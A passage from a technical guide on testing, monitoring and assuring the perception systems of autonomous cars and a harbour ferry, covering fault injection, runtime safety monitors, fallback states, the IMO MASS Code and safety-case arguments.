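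This makes the distance results hard to accept. In those conditions the average minimum distance was 6.89 m, 1.73 m less than the baseline of 8.62 m. If the 82% of runs without a malfunction had matched the baseline, the other 18% would need an average minimum distance of about −0.9 m, which is impossible. Something other than the malfunctions must have brought the cars closer together. The injection software may have slowed the control loop, for instance. The collision results are more credible because the odds of a collision rise with the probability of injection, from no significant change at 1% and 5% to 8.53 times the baseline at 50%.

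Nascimento and colleagues recommend that future studies report how often each malfunction was actually active. Testers should also leave the injection software running in the baseline, set to change nothing, so that any side effects appear in both groups.

### A toolkit for damaging sensor data

Possenti and colleagues published a toolkit that adds faults to recorded camera, lidar and radar data. It has 94 routines, grouped by the fault origins described earlier.

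| Sensor | All routines | Hardware | Environmental | Calibration | Software | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 41 | 15 | 13 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Lidar | 27 | 8 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Radar | 26 | 3 | 11 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

Faults that vary in strength have four severity levels: mild, moderate, severe and extreme. Some levels follow a physical formula. For example, if a fraction *f* of a radar's antenna elements fails, the signal gain falls by −20 log₁₀(1 − *f*) decibels, so losing a quarter of them lowers the gain by 2.5 dB. Many other levels are rules of thumb. The same level can differ in size between sensors. An extreme timing fault delays the data by eight frames, which is 0.8 s for the camera and the lidar but 2 s for the slower radar.

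The toolkit injects faults in bursts, which are runs of consecutive faulty frames. The tester can specify each burst or have the toolkit place them at random. A crack in the lens keeps the same shape throughout a burst, and an ageing laser can worsen from mild to extreme. The toolkit can leave the first and last frames of a recording clean, so a tracker can build up a normal history before the fault begins. It also records the fault, its severity and the random seed for every frame, so another team can reproduce the test exactly.

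The paper gives only qualitative examples, such as an image seen through a broken lens. It does not measure how many objects the faults make a detector miss or how they would change a car's driving. Recorded data could not be used to measure the effect on driving, because the recorded car follows the same route whatever the detector outputs. To measure collisions, a developer would have to apply the routines in a simulator where the car can react.

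### Choosing inputs by suspected weakness

Random test images mostly show situations that a detector handles well. In defect-based testing, testers look for inputs likely to expose a particular weakness, much as a programmer who suspects a division-by-zero error would enter a zero.

*Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) adapts this idea to learned perception. The tester chooses a measure of the test data's quality, such as how many combinations of weather and lighting the data cover, and identifies the kind of defect that this measure could help reveal. If the data fall short on the measure, the tester adds new examples and checks whether the network does worse on them, which would indicate a weakness. The tester can then repeat the process with another measure.

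Sahu and Carlan, for example, added artificial snow to the test images of a network that recognises stop signs. The network missed 3.33% of the signs in the original images and 32.6% in the snowy ones. Another network marks the parts of an image that show railway track and other objects. Its test images covered 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels, but this figure counts only labelled conditions, and the weather labels did not include fog. When Sahu and Carlan added artificial fog, the average overlap between the network's regions and the correct ones fell from 57.68% to 43.87%.

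The error rate on such a test set differs from the rate in ordinary use because the tester deliberately chose difficult inputs. If snow appeared in 1% of the stop-sign images, the overall miss rate would rise only from 3.33% to 3.62%. It is better to report the snow result separately, since the car may have to drive through snow for an hour.

### Simulators for ships

Maritime simulators provide much of what the ferry's builders would need. *ASVSim (AirSim for Surface Vehicles)* (2025) compares several of them. AILiveSim simulates cameras, lidar and radar but is not open source. The Marine Systems Simulator models ship motion in detail but has no integrated sensor simulation. It could still be useful for editing the object list, which requires only the vessels' positions and movements.

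Weather at sea affects a ship and its sensors at the same time. *A Robust Simulation Framework for Verification and Validation of Autonomous Maritime Navigation* (2026) describes a simulator in which weather changes both the waves and the sensors' performance. The simulator also includes water depths, so a tester can see whether a ferry that turns away from a phantom vessel runs aground.

*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes an automatic search for traffic that makes a ship's collision-avoidance software fail. A known weakness of the software is that it deals with threatening vessels in order of priority and cannot account for all of them at once. The search varies the routes of the other ships until one of them collides with the ship under test.

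The ferry's builders could first run such a search with perfect perception, to find which collisions the decision software causes on its own. They could then let the search also vary when a kayak disappears from the object list and for how long.

### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose the ferry completes 300 runs with an injected malfunction and never fails. If the true failure rate per run is *p*, the chance of *n* independent runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is about 5%, and it is smaller for higher failure rates. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

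More generally, the upper limit on the rate after *n* clean runs is about 3/*n*, so a limit of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. A single failure in 300 runs raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. Nascimento and colleagues ran each condition 50 times. Even if all 50 runs were clean, the limit would be 5.8%, well above their baseline collision rate of 1.3%, so they could draw conclusions only by pooling many conditions.

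The limit applies to runs in which the malfunction is present. If the malfunction occurs in only one crossing in 1,000, a failure rate below 1% in those runs means fewer than one failure in 100,000 crossings from this cause. This calculation depends on how often the malfunction occurs, which is usually unknown for learned perception.

The runs must also be independent samples of the situations that the ferry will meet. If all 300 use the same kayak on the same course and differ only in sensor noise, they provide little evidence about other kayaks. In a simulator without random variation, 300 repeats provide no more evidence than one run. The count also has to start again, with new runs, after a repair. If the ferry fails in run 180 and the developers change the software until it passes the same 300 runs, the repair may work only in those runs.

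### When the fault begins and how long it lasts

Many injected faults have no effect because of when they occur. Suppose the car's camera sends no images for 1.5 s and no other sensor detects the pedestrian who steps out 45 m ahead. The car normally starts braking 0.5 s after she becomes visible, but it can start as late as 1.75 s after she appears and still stop short of her. It will therefore hit her only if the images return more than 1.25 s after she appears, so the outage must begin less than 0.25 s before she appears, or later. If the car still brakes for a confirmed pedestrian during an outage, the outage must also begin before the tracker confirms her, 0.4 s after she appears.

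The dangerous window is only 0.65 s long. If the tester starts the outage at a random moment in a one-minute drive, the start falls in the window about 1% of the time. About three of 300 such runs would therefore test the dangerous case, and even if all three passed, the failure rate in that case could still be 63%. A much better method is to tie the outage to the pedestrian's appearance and move its start in steps of 0.1 s, from 1.5 s before she appears to 0.5 s after, which takes 21 runs.

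The duration of an injected fault needs the same care. In the intermittent mode that Nascimento and colleagues used, the software set at random whether the malfunction was active in each control cycle, about 69 times a second. Even at a probability of 50%, a car disappeared for only two cycles at a time on average, or 0.03 s. In the permanent mode, it was missing for the whole run. Real detectors often miss an object, such as a pedestrian in dark clothes against a hedge, for a second or two. Neither mode represents this well, but bursts of a set length, like those in the toolkit, would.

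### Combinations that are too many to run

The toolkit's 94 routines form 4,371 pairs. If each pair needs 300 runs of one minute, a single computer would take two and a half years to test them all. Allowing four severity levels for each fault multiplies this by 16, to 40 years, though the true figure is lower because some faults are either on or off. With 1,000 computers, a large company could finish in about two weeks, but combinations of three faults would take the same computers almost five years.

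Testing the 136 pairs of rows in the ferry's worksheet would take 40,800 runs. That is manageable if the tester edits the object list, because the simulator then doesn't have to generate camera images and can run much faster than real time.

Sensor-level tests should start with pairs of faults that share a cause, because these will occur together more often than by chance. Heavy rain, for example, degrades the camera, lidar and radar at once. The toolkit handles the three sensors separately, so to reproduce the rain, the tester has to schedule all three faults for the same moments. Each sensor can have only one fault per frame, so combining two faults in the same camera frame, such as dead pixels and glare, would require changing the toolkit.

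Testers can also cover every pair of settings without running every combination. Five factors with four settings each, such as weather, speed, traffic, type of fault and start time, give 1,024 combinations, but sixteen well-chosen runs can include every pair once. These runs can reveal a gross design error, but a single run per pair gives almost no information about how often that pair leads to failure.

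### Simulated and real faults

An artificial fault may be milder or harsher than the real one. Snow added to an image, for example, does not hide lane markings or make the road slippery as real snow does. A network may also react to oddities in the artificial effect. In one test, Sahu and Carlan altered images to produce patterns of neuron activity that the original images had not triggered, and the stop-sign network missed 98.33% of the signs. This result may reflect the strangeness of the images more than conditions on the road. Sahu and Carlan recommend checking whether such artificial inputs could occur within the ODD.

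One way to narrow the gap is to learn error models from recordings. Nascimento and colleagues mention some that reproduce how errors develop over time, which would make the duration of missed detections more realistic. But these models can reproduce only errors similar to those in the recordings, so an unfamiliar type of boat would still need a hand-made test.

A more direct check is to compare the artificial fault with a real one. The ferry's builders could film the same kayaks through a clean window and a salt-covered one, add artificial salt to the clean images, and run the detector on both sets of salted images. If it misses 30% of the kayaks through real salt but only 12% through artificial salt, the artificial salt is too mild, and passing the test would be falsely reassuring. If the artificial salt is harsher than real salt, a pass is still valid, but a failure may not occur in reality.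 The builders could then repeat the most worrying cases in closed water, with a dummy in a remotely controlled kayak.

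## How to detect a malfunction in operation and fall back safely

A runtime monitor, also called a safety monitor, checks the system while it operates and triggers a corrective action when something is wrong. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) surveys the research on such monitors. Designers keep monitors simple because simple components are easier to make reliable. Traditional monitors check the machine's decisions but often rely on its world model being correct, so they are little help when that model is wrong.

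### What the monitor should check

The hazards from a HAZOP have to become rules that a monitor can evaluate. For a factory robot, the monitor can check the objective "must not collide with a human" by comparing the robot's braking distance with the distance a laser measures to the nearest obstacle. Ferreira and colleagues explain that this is harder for a car because a laser cannot distinguish a pedestrian, for whom the car must stop, from a moving vehicle, for which it may only need to slow slightly. A car that stopped for everything the laser detected would be of little use, so the monitor has to check the learned perception itself. The distance rule is still worth keeping for the last few metres, where the car should brake for any solid object in its path.

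The right reaction depends on what misled the network. Removing noise from an image or switching to a backup camera may help if the first camera is faulty, but not if a dog crosses the road and the network has no class for dogs. Ferreira and colleagues also rule out backup sensors for known objects in unusual positions, such as an overturned lorry. That seems too strong if the backup is a different type of sensor, since a lidar can measure the distance to a lorry on its side.

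### Lost and late data

A heartbeat is a short message that a component sends at fixed intervals to show that it is running. A timer like the one described earlier for camera frames can raise an alarm when the heartbeats stop. If the camera sends the heartbeats, they continue after the detector has crashed, so it is safer to attach a heartbeat to each new object list, along with a frame counter and the capture time of the oldest data used.

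The monitor can then detect lost, repeated and reordered frames by checking that the counter has gone up by one. It can also check that the data are not too old. The age limit depends on the sensor and might be 150 ms for a camera and 40 s for AIS, as suggested earlier.

These checks are dependable because the correct answer is known in advance, but they rely on accurate clocks. If the camera's clock is 0.2 s fast, an image that is 0.3 s old appears to be 0.1 s old and passes. A fresh image from the same camera would have a capture time in the future, so the monitor should also reject images with future capture times. A frozen image with new counters and timestamps also passes unless the monitor compares successive images. These checks cannot detect misleading content in a fresh image.

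### Degraded images

The simplest image-quality checks measure brightness, contrast and noise, and compare them with values from the training images. Ferreira and colleagues report that engineers have used such checks to find water droplets in driving images. They are good at detecting sensor defects and changes in weather or light, but they miss unfamiliar objects.

A more elaborate check uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. Because the autoencoder is trained only on normal images, it rebuilds abnormal ones badly, and the monitor raises an alarm when the difference between the original and the rebuilt image exceeds a threshold. The autoencoder and the detector are separate networks that may have learned different features, so the detector can still misread an image that the autoencoder rebuilds well.

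The ferry has an advantage here because it passes the same piers on every crossing. Suppose salt lowers the contrast of the camera image by 1% per crossing. Nobody would notice the change between crossings, but after 30 crossings the edge of a pier would have 26% less contrast than in a reference image taken through a clean window. Comparing a near pier with a distant one helps to distinguish salt from fog, as it does with lidar returns.

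A sharp, well-lit image of a kayak that the detector labels "buoy" passes all of these checks.

### Missed objects

A monitor can find missed objects by comparing data from different sensors. Ferreira and colleagues describe one monitor that uses lidar points to check how a network has divided an image into regions, and another that compares detections from two cameras with similar views. If the detector finds an object in only one camera's image, it may have missed that object in the other. These comparisons can check an object's position and shape, but a simple sensor cannot confirm its class.

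A disagreement between sensors is also not enough to identify which one is wrong. If the ferry's radar often misses kayaks in choppy water, it is normal for only the camera to detect one, and the monitor should not count this against the camera. The monitor needs an estimate of how likely each sensor is to detect each kind of object in the current conditions.

Agreement between sensors does not rule out an error that they all share. In the earlier example, where 5% of each sensor's misses had a shared cause, comparing the camera with the radar could expose at most about 95% of the camera's misses. In the remaining cases, both sensors report open water, and the monitor treats their agreement as confirmation.

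A system can find errors shared by its sensors by checking whether they detect objects known to be there. If the chart shows a buoy 150 m ahead and neither the camera nor the radar detects it, either the buoy is gone or both sensors are failing. A car can do the same with lamp posts on its map. This test can reveal failures caused by heavy rain or a shared power fault, but detecting a large steel buoy doesn't prove that the sensors would detect a kayak.

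### Changing classes and flickering objects

Some monitors check whether successive outputs are consistent. For example, an object should not keep appearing and disappearing, and a vehicle should not become a bicycle. According to Ferreira and colleagues, engineers can write such rules by hand or have software learn them from data. The software might learn, for instance, the usual size of a detected object in each part of the image. Either kind of rule would have detected many inconsistencies in the seconds before the Uber crash in Tempe.

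A stable error, such as a kayak that is always labelled a buoy, passes these checks unless the monitor also compares the label with the object's motion.

Consistency checks can also reject correct detections. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van appears suddenly in the middle of the image, as a false detection might. The monitor should therefore make the vehicle more cautious and never delete an object because it appeared unexpectedly.

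### Unfamiliar inputs

Monitors for unfamiliar inputs try to detect when the network receives data unlike its training data. Some run several networks and measure how much their outputs differ. Others record which artificial neurons respond to the training images, then check whether new inputs produce patterns not seen in training. If one run takes 50 ms, ten runs one after another take half a second, which is too long for a car.

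A more basic problem is that a network can be right about unfamiliar images and wrong about familiar ones. Suppose it is wrong on 20 of 50 unfamiliar images and 19 of 950 familiar ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliarity would flag all 50 unfamiliar images, 30 of them needlessly, and miss 19 of the 39 errors. Ferreira and colleagues therefore want developers to judge monitors by how well they find the network's errors. In an earlier benchmark by some of the same researchers, several methods gave unsatisfactory results despite good figures in the original papers.

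### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one camera frame in 10,000 is faulty, and a monitor flags 95% of faulty frames and 1% of good ones. A million frames then give the following result:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty frames | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Good frames | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.94%) are real. The monitor is fairly accurate, but good frames are so much more common than faults that false alarms on a small share of them outnumber the real alarms. At ten frames a second, it raises a false alarm every ten seconds on average, so a car that braked at each one would be undrivable.

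One remedy is to act only when several frames in a row are flagged. The formula for the tracker's average wait also applies here, with *p* = 0.01 for good frames and 0.95 for faulty ones. Suppose each fault lasts 10 s, or 100 frames, so that one fault occurs every 28 hours.

| Flagged frames in a row | Average time between false alarms | Average delay in detecting a fault | Share of alarms that are real |
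|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 s | 0.11 s | Below 1% |
| 2 | 17 minutes | 0.22 s | About 1% |
| 3 | 28 hours | 0.33 s | About 50% |
| 4 | 117 days | 0.46 s | About 99% |

The last column counts each fault as one alarm. Going from one frame to four adds a delay of about a third of a second, during which a car at 15 m/s travels 5 m. That delay is worth accepting for salt on a lens, which builds up over hours, but not for a pedestrian who has just stepped into the road.

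The false-alarm figures are correct only if the monitor's mistakes are independent, which they usually aren't. If a tunnel or low sun causes the monitor to fail, it will flag every frame for as long as the condition lasts. Suppose the 1% of good frames it flags all come in stretches of 10 s. The monitor then raises a false alarm every 17 minutes, or about 100 for each real fault, and waiting for four frames removes none of them. The developers have to find the conditions that cause these stretches and improve the monitor for them.

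Requiring several flagged frames in a row also misses short and intermittent faults. If every second frame is blank, the monitor will hardly ever flag three in a row. A rule of three flagged frames out of the last five would catch this fault, but if the monitor's mistakes are independent, it raises a false alarm about every five hours instead of every 28. Adding monitors also makes false alarms more frequent. Five monitors that each raise one every 28 hours together raise one every five or six hours.

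A graded response makes false alarms less disruptive. For example, a car could slow slightly after two flagged frames and firmly after four. Developers can also design the system to ignore errors that pose no danger at the time. Ferreira and colleagues cite work showing that a missed obstacle is dangerous only at certain combinations of speed and distance.

### How to judge a monitor

Accuracy is a poor measure when faults are rare. The monitor in the example classifies 99.0% of frames correctly, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would classify 99.99% correctly. Ferreira and colleagues list alternatives, including the share of faults caught and the share of alarms that are real. Another common measure is the share of faults caught when the monitor is set to accept 95% of good inputs. At ten frames a second, a monitor with that setting would flag a good frame every two seconds on average.

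A monitor that performs well on single frames may still not prevent accidents. Developers can test this by running the same simulated scenarios with and without it. Suppose that without the monitor, the ferry collides in 40 of 1,000 crossings with injected faults. With the monitor, it collides in 12, but it also stops needlessly in 60 of 1,000 crossings without faults. Ferreira and colleagues describe measures of the gain in safety, the remaining hazard and the loss of availability for such comparisons. Developers should also examine the 12 remaining collisions, because a sudden stop may have caused some of them.

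In one study that the survey cites, researchers combined four monitors for an aircraft that uses a neural network to steer itself on the ground. In the experimental data, the monitors always kept the aircraft from running off the runway. This is encouraging, but a taxiing aircraft follows a marked runway and meets few unexpected events, and it is much easier to keep safe once stopped than a ferry that stops in a current.

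### From slowing down to stopping

Research on monitors often doesn't cover what the vehicle should do after an alarm. The response should match what the monitor detected.

| Finding | Driverless car | Harbour ferry |
|---|---|---|
| No camera data | Slow down; use lidar and radar | Slow to 3 knots; use radar; alert the operator |
| One sensor contradicts two others | Drop it and slow down | Drop it and widen the margins |
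| An object's class keeps changing | Keep its track; use the widest margin of the possible classes | The same, and slow down before a right-of-way question arises |
| Unfamiliar object | Slow down; assume it may move | The same, and show it to the operator |
| All sensors degraded | Leave the traffic lane if possible and stop | Move to a safe place if possible; hold position or anchor |

Ignoring a faulty sensor removes its errors but also any useful information it provides. If the ferry stops using its camera, it may no longer detect kayaks reliably, so it also has to slow down. Software can sometimes repair the data instead, for example by removing haze from an image. The repaired image may look better but still lack the information the haze hid, so the car should not return to full speed because of the repair alone.

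A car should slow down until it can stop within the distance at which its perception still works. If the brakes take 0.5 s to act and then slow the car at 6 m/s², a car at speed *v* needs 0.5*v* + *v*²/12 metres to stop. If smoke reduces the detection distance to 20 m, the highest safe speed is about 12.8 m/s (46 km/h). At 10 m, it is about 8.4 m/s (30 km/h).

Ferreira and colleagues note that the usual last resorts are to hand control to a human driver or to brake hard. Handing over is dangerous when the driver has only seconds to react, and impossible in a driverless car. Braking hard can be dangerous on a motorway. On a town street, a car that slows gently at 2 m/s² from 15 m/s stops in 7.5 s and 56 m. Remaining stationary there is often an adequate fallback state, though not on a level crossing or in front of a fire station.

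### Why a ship cannot simply stop

If the ferry slows at 0.1 m/s², it needs 62 s and about 190 m to stop from 12 knots, and then it begins to drift. A current of 0.5 m/s carries it 30 m a minute, so it reaches a pier 150 m downstream in five minutes. It can hold its position with its thrusters, but only if they work and it can still measure its position.

A fallback state must not depend on the part that has failed, or the fallback can become a hazard. For example, if interference shifts the satellite position 100 m to the east, a ferry using that position to stay in one place will move 100 m to the west. After a position fault, the ferry should instead hold its place using radar distances to the piers, or anchor if the water is shallow enough and there are no cables on the bottom.

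Stopping also gains little time against an approaching vessel. In the earlier example, a motorboat heads straight for the ferry at 20 knots from 500 m away. If the ferry keeps its speed, they meet after 30 s. If it starts to slow down at once, they meet after 34 s. If it had already slowed to 3 knots because its monitor detected glare, they would meet after 42 s. The ferry therefore gains more time by slowing down at the first sign of poor perception than by stopping once the danger is visible.

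### What the IMO code requires

The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* in 2026. The code is voluntary and covers autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships, so it does not apply to a passenger ferry, but the ferry's builders could still use it as a model.

Under the code, each automated system has its own ODD and should be able to detect whether it is operating within it. The whole ship has an operational envelope, which describes what it can do safely, including with some systems degraded. If the ferry's radar fails on a clear day, the ferry may still be within its envelope, which would be a degraded state under the code. If glare then blinds the camera too, the ferry has left its envelope.

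Under section 8.4, a ship that leaves its envelope should enter a fallback state that its designers have defined in advance. The section sets several conditions:

- The designers should define how the ship enters the state and recovers from it, and it must be possible to test both.
- While the ship returns to its envelope, its response should avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the marine environment.
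- The designers should assess the risk of each fallback state and show that it prevents the situation from getting worse. Being in the state should not itself result in an intolerable risk.
- If the risk assessment calls for it, more than one independent fallback state should be available at any time in normal operation.
- The ship should be able to notify its crew and remote operators when it enters the state and while it remains there.

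For the ferry, holding position and anchoring could count as independent only if one fault cannot disable both. They would not be independent if the anchor needed the same electrical supply as the thrusters. Elsewhere in the code, IMO asks designers to consider foreseeable events that affect several systems at once, which would include heavy rain.

Under section 8.5 of the code, contingency plans should come into force if the ship deviates from its envelope beyond a predefined fallback state. For example, if a ferry's thrusters fail while it is holding its position and it drifts towards the pier, the plan might be to anchor, warn nearby vessels and call a tug. The code also lists an alert for when a ship has left its envelope and cannot enter a fallback state.

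Under Section 8.7, on human oversight, crew and remote operators responsible for the ship should be able to interpret the system's reports, supervise it, verify its decisions as appropriate, and intervene or override it. A human master is responsible for the ship in every mode of operation and should have the means to intervene. Operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation and take control, and should always be able and prepared to do so without risk to the outcome.

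The code does not specify how many seconds count as "ample time", and for some malfunctions no design could provide it. If the ferry first detects the motorboat at 200 m, it has 12 s, which is less than an operator is likely to need. The ferry can satisfy section 8.7 only if its envelope excludes such situations, for example by limiting its speed and closing the route when visibility is poor, or if its own fallback response keeps it safe until the operator is ready.

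### What a remote operator can add

Christensen and colleagues designed a system for the time between an alarm and the operator's takeover. A fast monitor compares the camera image with data from the vessel's earlier operation and raises an alarm if the scene is unusual. A slower vision-language model then either holds position or chooses one short manoeuvre from a set of paths that the software has already checked for open water. The operator can take over at any time with a joystick, and the system never changes the voyage plan. The system worked from alarm to takeover in a harbour trial.

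The monitor and the manoeuvre selector both use the camera, so a salt-covered lens could impair the perception, the alarm and the fallback together. The arrangement is better suited to an unusual scene in a clear image, such as a burning boat, than to a camera fault. To handle a camera fault, the ferry needs a fallback that uses radar or no outside sensors.

An operator ashore can help most when there are minutes to spare. They can recognise a dirty lens, radio another vessel's crew to ask what they intend to do, or decide to send the ferry back to its pier. The operator is a weak safeguard against a kayak that the system has not detected, because no alarm sounds.

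Operators' attention is also limited. Christensen and colleagues cite a controlled study in which people did worse supervising three vessels than one, and they know of no published demonstration that one person can reliably supervise several vessels in realistic conditions. If each of three ferries raised a false alarm every 17 minutes, their operator would receive one about every six minutes and might be dealing with a false alarm when a real one came.

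## How to set out the malfunctions in a safety case

By now the ferry's builders have a worksheet, risk ratings, test results and monitors. Someone who did not build the ferry has to judge whether it may carry passengers, and they cannot tell from separate documents how each result bears on that decision. A safety case connects the results to the decision. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) adopts a common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

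### Claims, arguments, evidence, context and assumptions

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), of the consultancy Adelard, wrote safety-case templates for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. In their terms, a claim is an assertion about a property of the system, such as "the ferry detects kayaks early enough to avoid them". Evidence is factual material, such as a trial report. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. An assumption is a claim that the builders assert without justification.

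Each claim also needs a context that states which ferry, route, weather and software version the claim covers. Without one, a trial in calm water could seem to support a claim about performance in waves.

The claim "The ferry is adequately safe" is too vague to test, so the builders break it down until evidence can support or refute each part. Bloomfield and colleagues allow five kinds of step. For the ferry, decomposition could give each worksheet row its own claim. Concretion replaces "early enough" with a number of seconds. Substitution treats results from a trial ferry as results for the passenger ferry. Calculation turns a rate of late reports into a rate of collisions. Evidence incorporation attaches the trial report.

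Every step needs a "side claim" to justify it. The substitution, for instance, is sound only if both ferries have the same cameras at the same height. Bloomfield and colleagues often leave side claims out of their outlines for brevity, but a real safety case must include them. They are a good place for a reviewer to look for mistakes.

### From a worksheet row to a measurable requirement

In the ferry's "existence, late" row, named using Molloy and McDermid's guideword method, a kayak first appears in the world model at 80 m, too close for the ferry to turn clear. Suppose the builders and the authority agree that late detection may cause at most one collision with a small craft in 100 years. If the ferry meets 500 small craft a year that it would hit unless it acted, it may detect at most one in 50,000 of them too late.

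*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) explains that if a vehicle can meet a requirement only by detecting an object, its perception must not fail more often than the requirement allows. Without another safeguard, the ferry's perception must therefore report late in no more than one encounter in 50,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 150,000 encounters without a late report, or more than 20 years at 20 trial encounters a day.

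The builders therefore divide the task between perception and a safeguard. Perception may be late in one encounter in 100, and the safeguard must prevent a collision in all but one in 500 of those cases. The safeguard slows the ferry to 3 knots whenever the camera cannot detect the harbour's buoys at their usual range. At that speed the ferry can stop in 12 m, and it takes 52 s to cover 80 m, compared with 13 s at full speed.

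| Part of the case | The ferry's entry | What a reviewer should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Daylight crossings at up to 12 knots; craft at least 3 m long | Do people also paddle at dusk, or swim across the route? |
| Claim | Late detection causes a collision in at most 1 encounter in 50,000 | Who accepted this limit, and who counted the 500 encounters a year? |
| Requirement | Perception reports a craft at least 40 s before the ferry would reach it, in 99% of encounters | Is 40 s enough for a motorboat? Does 99% refer to encounters or camera frames? |
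| Safeguard | Slow to 3 knots when buoys are not detected at their usual range | Does it work for every cause of late detection? |
| Evidence | 1 late report in 600 trial encounters; no collision in 1,500 simulated runs with glare | Did the tests use the current software and many different kayaks? |
| Assumption | Trial kayaks are as easy to detect as the public's | Has anyone compared them? |
| Remaining risk | A collision in at most 1 encounter in 63,000 | Do the calculation's steps hold for the same cases? |

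The last figure comes from two test results. One late report in 600 encounters gives an upper limit of 0.79% at 95% confidence, and 1,500 clean runs give an upper limit of 0.2% for failures of the safeguard. Multiplying the two limits gives one in 63,000, which appears to meet the target. The combined figure has slightly weaker support than either result, because the chance that both limits hold is guaranteed only to be at least 90%.

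The cause of the one late report could be a more serious problem. Suppose it was a kayak pointing straight at the ferry in clear weather. As calculated earlier, the camera cannot detect such a kayak until it is 50 m away. The camera still detects the buoys normally, so the ferry does not slow down. If one in ten late reports has this cause, the safeguard will not act in up to 0.079% of encounters. That is up to one encounter every two and a half years, about 40 times the agreed limit unless the kayaker gets out of the way.

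The 1,500 simulated runs are good evidence about glare, but they were also used in the argument as evidence about a cause they did not cover. More runs with glare would not correct this. The builders could buy a camera with a higher resolution, or limit the ferry to 3 knots wherever kayaks cross its route. At 3 knots, with 5 s before it begins to slow, the ferry stops in about 20 m. A kayak approaching at 1.25 m/s covers another 25 m in that time, so the two still do not meet. The crossing would take longer, and the builders would have to write a new claim and test it.

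Even then, some risk remains. The claim does not cover swimmers or craft shorter than 3 m, and the summer's kayaks may differ from those in the trial. The safety case should list these limits and name the person who accepted them.

### Dividing the work between SACE and AMLAS

SACE, the method by Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York, covers the whole ferry. It splits the claim that the ferry is safe into a claim about operation inside its defined conditions and another about operation outside them. The method has eight stages, each with a template for part of the argument.

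| SACE stage | What the ferry's builders would have to show |
|---|---|
| Operating context | Their description of the harbour, its traffic and its weather is good enough |
| Hazardous scenarios | They have identified the dangerous situations, such as holding a course towards a kayak |
| Safe operating concept | Their rules for safe behaviour, such as slowing down in glare, deal with those situations |
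| Safety requirements | The 40 s requirement preserves the purpose of the rules |
| Design | The chosen sensors and computers can meet the requirements |
| Hazardous failures | They have dealt with failures that the design introduces, such as a shared fuse |
| Operation out of context | The ferry recognises fog that is too thick for it and remains safe |
| Verification | Tests and analysis confirm that the ferry meets its requirements |

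At each level of the design, the builders must either give evidence that a requirement is met or pass it on to the level below. SACE stops at the requirements for subsystems such as perception. A companion method, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems), covers learned components such as the camera network. *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy* (Barker, Groom and Hussain, 2025) describes AMLAS as a structured approach to data management, verification and evidence for machine learning, but says it is not yet tailored to the most safety-critical uses.

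A requirement can lose its meaning when one team passes it to another. The ferry's engineers might translate "report a kayak 40 s ahead" into "detect kayaks in 90% of frames" for the team that trains the network. As in the earlier comparison of pedestrian detectors, a network could meet that target and still miss the same kayak in every frame. The team therefore also needs a limit on how long any one kayak may go undetected.

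*The missing link* (2021) found that earlier templates gave little detail on how to connect requirements for the whole system with those for a learned component. One published framework for a driverless vehicle ended in claims such as "The systems engineering process is appropriate for safety critical design", which would be hard to refute with a test result.

*Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses a model of collision severity to set limits on errors in an object's measured state, and a Bayesian model to set limits on uncertainty about whether the object exists. It then divides the requirements among components using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that credits each participant with what it adds on average. Suppose the ferry's camera alone detects 90% of kayaks, its radar alone 60%, and both together 99%.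 The camera adds 90 points if it is counted first and 39 if it is counted second, so its share is the average, 64.5 points, which leaves 34.5 for the radar. The rule can divide a target consistently, but the builders still have to measure how often the two sensors fail together.

### From causes to mitigations and evidence

Abrecht and colleagues at Bosch list fourteen "safety concerns", which are sources of functional insufficiency in a neural network. They sort the concerns into four categories: the open world the vehicle operates in, the data, the network's characteristics, and how developers evaluate the network. They focus on problems because mitigations usually depend on the system. The table lists eight of these concerns and adds examples, mitigations and evidence for the ferry.

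| Concern | Example on the ferry | Mitigation | Evidence for the safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete coverage of the ODD | Few training images show kayaks at dusk | Record more crossings at dusk | Results for each combination of craft and light |
| Change over time | Electric surfboards become popular | Watch for unfamiliar craft and retrain | Yearly counts of new craft and late reports |
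| Leakage between datasets | Nearly identical frames are in both the training and test sets | Put each day's recordings in only one set | A record of the split and a test set kept from developers |
| Poor labels | Annotators overlook distant kayaks | Have a second person label a random sample | The rate at which the two disagree |
| Domain mismatch | Training images come from a camera mounted lower down | Record with the ferry's own camera | Results on images from the ferry |
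| Unreliable confidence | The network gives wrong labels high scores | Calibrate the scores | The share of correct labels at each score, including for rare craft |
| Brittleness | A kayak disappears when the light changes slightly | Add a different type of sensor | The length of gaps in detection in glare and spray |
| Evaluation that ignores safety | Good results on large ships hide late reports of kayaks | Score the craft that matter most separately | Late reports per encounter |

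The same wrong output can have several causes, so a safety case has to identify which cause each mitigation addresses. If annotators overlooked distant kayaks, adding more images labelled by the same people will repeat the mistake. If those people also labelled the test set, the test may count the network's failure to detect distant kayaks as correct.

A test set can also lose its value gradually. Abrecht and colleagues point out that information leaks when developers repeatedly evaluate new models on the same withheld data. If the ferry's team tries 50 versions and keeps the one with the fewest late reports, part of its advantage may be luck. The team should test the chosen version once more on new recordings and use only that result in the safety case.

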